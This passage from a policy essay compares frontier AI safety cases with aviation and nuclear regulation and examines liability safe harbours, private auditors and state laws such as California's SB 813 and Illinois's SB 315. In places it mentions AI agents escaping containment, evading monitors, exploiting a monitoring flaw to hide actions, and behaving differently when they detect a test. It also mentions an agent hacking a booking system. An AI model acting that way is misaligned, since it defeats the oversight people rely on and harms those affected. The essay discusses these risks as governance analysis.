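Suppose a developer argues that each of the three safeguards fails in 1 run in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 1 run in a million. But an agent skilled enough to escape containment may also be skilled at evading the monitor. If monitoring misses half the escapes, all three fail in 1 run in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. An expert regulator would test the independence assumption first, much as the FAA should have tested Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions.

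### Who could judge OpenAI's case

Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the managers responsible for training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The table compares the internal reviewers with outsiders who might review safety cases instead.

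| Possible judge | What it can see | Power over a training run | Independence from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead, head of safety and chief scientist | Everything | Each can veto it | None; they are employees |
| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | What the company brings to it | Oversees the company's decisions | Partial; it belongs to the foundation behind the company |
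| Four outside assessors | Models, code, data and staff, as each assessment requires | None; they report | Separate organisations, on terms agreed with OpenAI |
| American and British government testers | What OpenAI volunteers | None of their own | Independent, but reliant on its cooperation |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models it demands under the AI Act | Can restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the act | Independent |

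The people with a clear veto over a training run all work for OpenAI, so they are in much the same position as Boeing's designees. A veto is still worth having, and OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests went badly. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, in his suit against the company, alleges a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. If he is right, a manager who vetoes a run will face the same pressure as a designee who delayed an aircraft.

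Outsiders can judge at least part of a safety case. Over three weeks in July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses in its monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. A claim that this monitoring would catch misbehaviour would therefore have been too confident. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, while the public got a summary from which the company could remove sensitive details.

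A larger trial began in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its safeguards. A good safety case requires breaking the argument into claims that somebody else can test. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence that supports a finding. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns only from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

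Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could share lessons between companies, as the nuclear operators' institute does, but it would lack the regulator's backing that the institute has, because no American law yet requires a safety case before a training run.

### How frontier AI differs

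Aviation has a numerical safety target, and the HSE can compare a platform's leaks with those on hundreds of others. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. A regulator could limit how often agents escape from tests, but the escape rate would not measure the risk of an engineered pandemic. Without a measure, a developer and a regulator can read the same safety case and reasonably disagree about whether it succeeds. thezvi doubts that even OpenAI's full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would give a regulator more incidents to count.

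Investigators have also had many crashes and blowouts to learn from, and each one improved the next safety case. AI has no such record of catastrophes. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, wants AI companies to run their laboratories with the rigour of nuclear plants. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he also calls for a new science of controlling autonomous systems. Nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave when a pump fails, and Robinson is in effect asking for the knowledge to make such calculations for AI.

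A tester can run an exact copy of an AI model thousands of times without hurting anybody, which isn't possible with a platform or a house. But a model may detect that it is being tested and act differently, whereas a platform behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. A perfect score could therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. Because of this problem, OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to measure how often a model detects a test and changes its behaviour.

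Speed may be the hardest difference to manage. Boeing spent about five years getting the MAX certified, and Britain gave the HSE two years to assess the first round of safety cases. OpenAI shelved the successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after Astra's release. If Apollo's four-month assessment had covered a single model, the company might have replaced it several times before the report appeared.

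A regulator could cope by thoroughly examining the parts that change slowly once, then requiring a shorter case for each new model. These parts include the sandbox, the monitoring system and the rules for pausing a run, which can serve many models. The regulator would have to reopen the full assessment whenever a model became much better at hacking, because the existing sandbox might not contain it. The FAA faced a similar choice with the MAX, which it certified as an amended version of an aircraft from 1967.

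## Liability protection in return for outside verification

A government that can't examine every developer in depth could approve private organisations to do it. Developers need a reason to cooperate with these organisations, and several proposals offer them a safe harbour from liability. The protection ranges from complete immunity to a small advantage in front of a jury.

### Three strengths of protection

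Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to impersonate bank staff, steals $30 million from pensioners, and disappears with the money. The victims sue the chatbot's developer for negligence. Internal emails show that a month earlier the developer had switched off a fraud filter because it was annoying paying customers. The developer held a valid certificate from an approved body throughout.

Under full immunity, the judge dismisses the case when the developer produces its certificate. The pensioners probably never see the emails.

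Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes that the developer was careful until the victims prove otherwise. How much this helps the developer depends on how much proof the law requires to rebut the presumption. Victims in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption that any credible evidence can rebut changes very little. If the law requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which is well above the usual standard of more likely than not, evidence that would win an ordinary negligence case may not be enough.

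If certification is only evidence of care, the jury hears about both the certificate and the emails and decides how much weight to give each. American courts generally treat compliance with safety rules this way already.

Now suppose the filter would have prevented the theft, and that leaving it on would have cost the developer $10 million in lost business. The table uses invented chances of winning.

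| Effect of the certificate | Pensioners' chance of winning | Developer's expected damages | Cheaper choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | 0% | $0 | Switch the filter off |
| Presumption that only clear and convincing evidence can overcome | 20% | $6 million | Switch the filter off |
| Evidence of care | 50% | $15 million | Leave the filter on |

In the first two rows, the filter stays on only if the certifying body requires it and checks. Stronger liability protection therefore makes the public more dependent on the certifying body.

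A presumption of care would not help a developer facing strict liability, because care is not in dispute there. Only immunity would.

### Ball's proposal

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, offers developers something close to the first row of the table, with an exception for serious misconduct. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the AI industry.
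2. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security, which should demand more care than developers would otherwise take.
3. A developer can apply to any licensed body or stay out of the scheme and remain under ordinary tort law.
4. The body certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
5. While a developer holds a certificate, people harmed by users' misuse of its models cannot sue it in tort, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
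6. The body can withdraw the protection from a developer that stops complying.
7. The commission audits the bodies and can revoke the licence of a negligent one. Every developer that the body certified then loses its protection.

The shield covers only misuse by others. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the July break-in, because Ball would keep developers liable for what escapes from their own tests. Claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes would also survive. Agents make it harder to tell what counts as misuse. The Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class had not asked his agent to hack the booking system, so a court would have to decide whether he had misused the agent.

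Ball also suggests a weaker version for legislators who find full protection too generous. If the harm exceeded $500 million in property damage, or some number of deaths, the protection would be reduced to a rebuttable presumption or removed. He notes that a neutral party would then have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit began.

### Whether the premises hold

Ball's first premise is that lawsuits are a poor way to deal with misuse. Besides his objections about unpredictable juries and rich defendants, he cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85 per cent under the federal vaccine scheme. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his proposal doesn't include one. The pensioners would receive nothing unless somebody caught the thief. A legislature could fix this by charging certified developers a levy and paying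 victims from it.

Ball also assumes that private bodies can learn what government agencies cannot. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, by the law professor Hadfield (2026), makes the fullest case for this. It argues that regulators will need new technology for testing and monitoring because there is no settled science for predicting how frontier models will behave, and that private bodies could raise money from investors to develop it. Ball took much of his scheme from an earlier paper by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

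The difficulty is that the market is small. If five frontier developers each paid $5 million a year, three competing bodies would earn an average of about $8 million each, far less than Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. Smaller developers would add to these fees, but most of their money would pay for examining less dangerous models. The bodies would also recruit from the companies they certify, so Ball suggests making such recruits sell their shares and keeping recent industry employees off the bodies' boards.

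The most doubtful premise is that the bodies will compete on rigour. Developers choose their own body, so a body may win clients most easily by asking less of them. Ball addresses this with the collective penalty in the seventh step. If a body is lax and certifies a developer whose model causes a disaster, its other clients lose their protection too, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax bodies.

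The threat of losing protection deters developers from choosing a lax verification body only if they expect to lose it fairly soon. Suppose meeting a strict body's demands costs $20 million a year more than meeting a lax body's, and losing protection would cost a developer $200 million. Choosing the lax body saves money unless its yearly chance of losing its licence is more than 10 percentage points higher than the strict body's. A commission that waited for disasters would revoke licences much less often than that, so it has to identify lax bodies before anything goes wrong.

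The government's ability to oversee private regulators depends partly on what it has to measure. In Hadfield's version, every developer must engage a licensed body, and the government first sets the required outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing methods do. In Ball's version, each body writes its own standard, so the commission has to judge both the standard and how well the body applies it. Hadfield accepts that the integrity of her scheme "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to regulate the private regulators.

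### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep such bodies honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required heavily polluting factories to hire and pay outside auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there with the state regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

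Researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors for two years. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people. Factories audited under the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations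 (a measure of how much factories differ from one another), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The researchers changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. Applied to AI, the results still pose a difficulty for Ball, because his bodies compete to be chosen by developers and random assignment removes that choice. As a compromise, bodies could compete for licences and the state could then assign them to developers, giving more work to those whose findings are confirmed by a repeat test.

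Repeat tests also require something measurable. A second engineer can recheck emissions by putting a probe in the same chimney, but no instrument measures "heightened care". Officials could more easily recheck narrow claims, such as how many planted cases of misbehaviour a developer's monitoring system catches.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when clients choose among officially recognised private judges. Before the financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities paid agencies to rate them, and could choose whichever agency promised the best rating. Government rules gave the ratings legal weight, for example by restricting some investors to highly rated bonds.

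Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Of the securities given that rating in 2006, 83 per cent were later downgraded.

More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied corporate bonds during the years when Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch's share of the ratings in an industry rose, the other two agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

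Ball could fairly reply that the banks faced no collective penalty, since Moody's other clients did not automatically lose their ratings when it was careless. But officials find it hard to use a penalty that affects every client when there are few certifying bodies. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch all kept their registrations after the crisis because removing one would have disrupted much of the bond market. If two bodies certified five AI developers, revoking one body's licence could immediately expose two or three developers to lawsuits, so the commission would also hesitate to revoke it.

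Making a lax verification body pay would be less disruptive. The commission could require each body to post a bond, as Texas requires of oil drillers, and confiscate it if the body's work is careless, without affecting its clients.

### How California's shield disappeared

California's legislature considered an even broader version of Ball's exchange. State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapy, but he replaced its text with an AI bill a month later, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025). McNerney's office said that developers who met voluntary standards would be eligible for "certain legal protections". The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, and Ball was a fellow there.

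The bill's protections were sweeping, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). If a model or application was certified at the time of an injury, nobody could recover damages for personal injury or property damage it caused, except for intentional misconduct. Ball's proposal would have protected developers only against liability for users' misuse, and not if the developers were grossly negligent. The bill had neither limit, and it also protected deployers. The committee's staff gave the example of a taxi company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and uses it anyway. If one of its cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Deployers would also have had a reason not to look for faults, since harm from a fault they didn't know about could not count as intentional.

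Revoking a certificate after the injury would not have helped the family, because only the certificate's status at the time of the injury mattered. The committee also worried that certifying bodies would lower their standards to attract clients, and doubted that the attorney general could monitor them. The bill barred him from changing a body's plan and left each body to audit its own independence.

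McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that any admissible evidence the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it, which made it a weak form of presumption. The committee described the cost to the state's justice department as "unknown, potentially significant".

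By January 2026 the bill had lost the presumption as well. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability protection among the bill's provisions, and the trade group TechNet complained that the scheme now lacked clear incentives. Consumer lawyers, who had fought the immunity, also remained opposed.

Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to undergo audits and contains neither immunity nor a presumption. If a developer is sued, an audit performed under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's summary, suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. The wording also lets plaintiffs use an audit against a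 developer, as the pensioners could if an auditor had warned the chatbot company about its fraud filter.

California kept Ball's private verification bodies but dropped the liability protection he would have given developers for using them. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations and can suspend them for conflicts of interest or careless work. They may charge the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That rule would have done little in Gujarat, where auditors who wanted to be hired again the next year already knew which results the factory wanted. The software industry group BSA objects that the law sets few objective minimum qualifications for these organisations.

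### Registered auditors and compulsory audits

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) that industry should not "grade its own homework". From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may audit the internal controls and systems that an AI company needs to comply with California law. Auditors must keep their records for ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. An auditor's employee may not work on an audit if they had significant responsibility at the client for the matter under audit within the past 12 months. According to CalMatters, auditors also may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register.

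These rules deal with obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, but BSA warned of a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. He also asked for advice on stationing these organisations inside frontier developers and having them check the developers' risk assessments.

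Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An independent auditor must check each year whether the developer is complying with the act. The first audits are due in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

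The Illinois act requires developers to write and publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, and sets rules for auditors' access and the publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Because developers write their own frameworks, an auditor could find full compliance with a weak one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the features that distinguish the act from its Californian and New York models, and protection from lawsuits is not among them. Because the audit is mandatory, Illinois did not need to offer that protection in exchange.

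In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that they would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and offers no reward or penalty, and no court can enforce it. It may still matter in a negligence suit, because a plaintiff could argue that a signatory without a proper auditor had done less than the industry itself considered reasonable.

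### Shields without an outside check

Some legislators have proposed protecting developers from liability without requiring outside verification. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill concerns AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work for clients. A developer would be immune from civil suits over the AI's errors if it published a description of the model's abilities and limits and the specification that governs its behaviour. It would lose this immunity if it acted recklessly or committed fraud.

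Granting developers immunity for describing their models' weaknesses has some merit, because a doctor who knows a model's weaknesses can check its advice, and she would still be liable for her own carelessness. But the developer would write the description, and nobody would have to test whether it was accurate. Suppose an honest developer reports that its model gets 1 dosage in 500 wrong, while a less careful developer that ran fewer tests reports no known problem. The second may win more customers and have the same immunity until someone proves that it was reckless.

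Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised standard, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The company has to prove in court that it conformed, because no certificate settles the question beforehand. This approach suits computer security because, unlike frontier AI safety, it has detailed standards that many companies have used for years.

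### Federal floors and ceilings

A state's liability shield has limited reach. If California shields a developer, a Texan harmed in Texas could usually still sue under Texas law. Ball therefore prefers a federal scheme. Under the U.S. Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can decide how far preemption goes, and can either let states demand more than the federal rule (a floor) or forbid them from doing so (a ceiling).

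The choice affects lawsuits as well as state statutes. The Supreme Court has often treated damages under state tort law as state requirements, since a company that has to pay them will change what it does. A bill that overrides state "requirements" could therefore give developers immunity without mentioning liability. Congress can prevent this with a savings clause, which says that ordinary tort claims survive.

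| Federal rule | A stricter state audit law | A tort suit against a developer that met the federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Survives | Survives |
| Ceiling with a savings clause | Falls | Usually survives |
| Ceiling without a savings clause | Falls | May well fall |

A savings clause does not always preserve the right to sue. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a crash argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The federal safety act said that compliance with a federal standard did not exempt a manufacturer from liability. The Supreme Court rejected her claim anyway, because the regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. A federal AI rule that let developers choose their methods could likewise block a suit claiming that a developer chose the wrong one. The Court narrowed this reasoning in 2011, when it allowed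 a suit over a type of seat belt because the regulator had no important reason for preserving the manufacturer's choice. A careful drafter would still state that letting developers choose a method does not exempt them from liability for the resulting harm.

The main bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote. By November 2026, Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill would then set a minimum standard that states could exceed. The change implies that the version introduced would also have overridden some stricter laws. The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

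Under this kind of federal floor, Illinois could keep any audit duties stricter than the federal ones. Tort claims would also be less likely to be preempted, though an explicit savings clause would avoid years of argument about whether a jury's verdict counts as a stricter law. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her position will be stronger from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

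Medical device law offers a precedent for matching liability protection to the quality of the outside review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had reached the market through a quick federal review averaging about 20 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked a suit over a catheter that had gone through the full approval process of about 1,200 hours. The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring by METR and Redwood Research took roughly 240 hours. Apollo Research's assessment will take about 4,000 hours, more than the full device review, but it covers only four claims, and Apollo cannot keep a model off the market.
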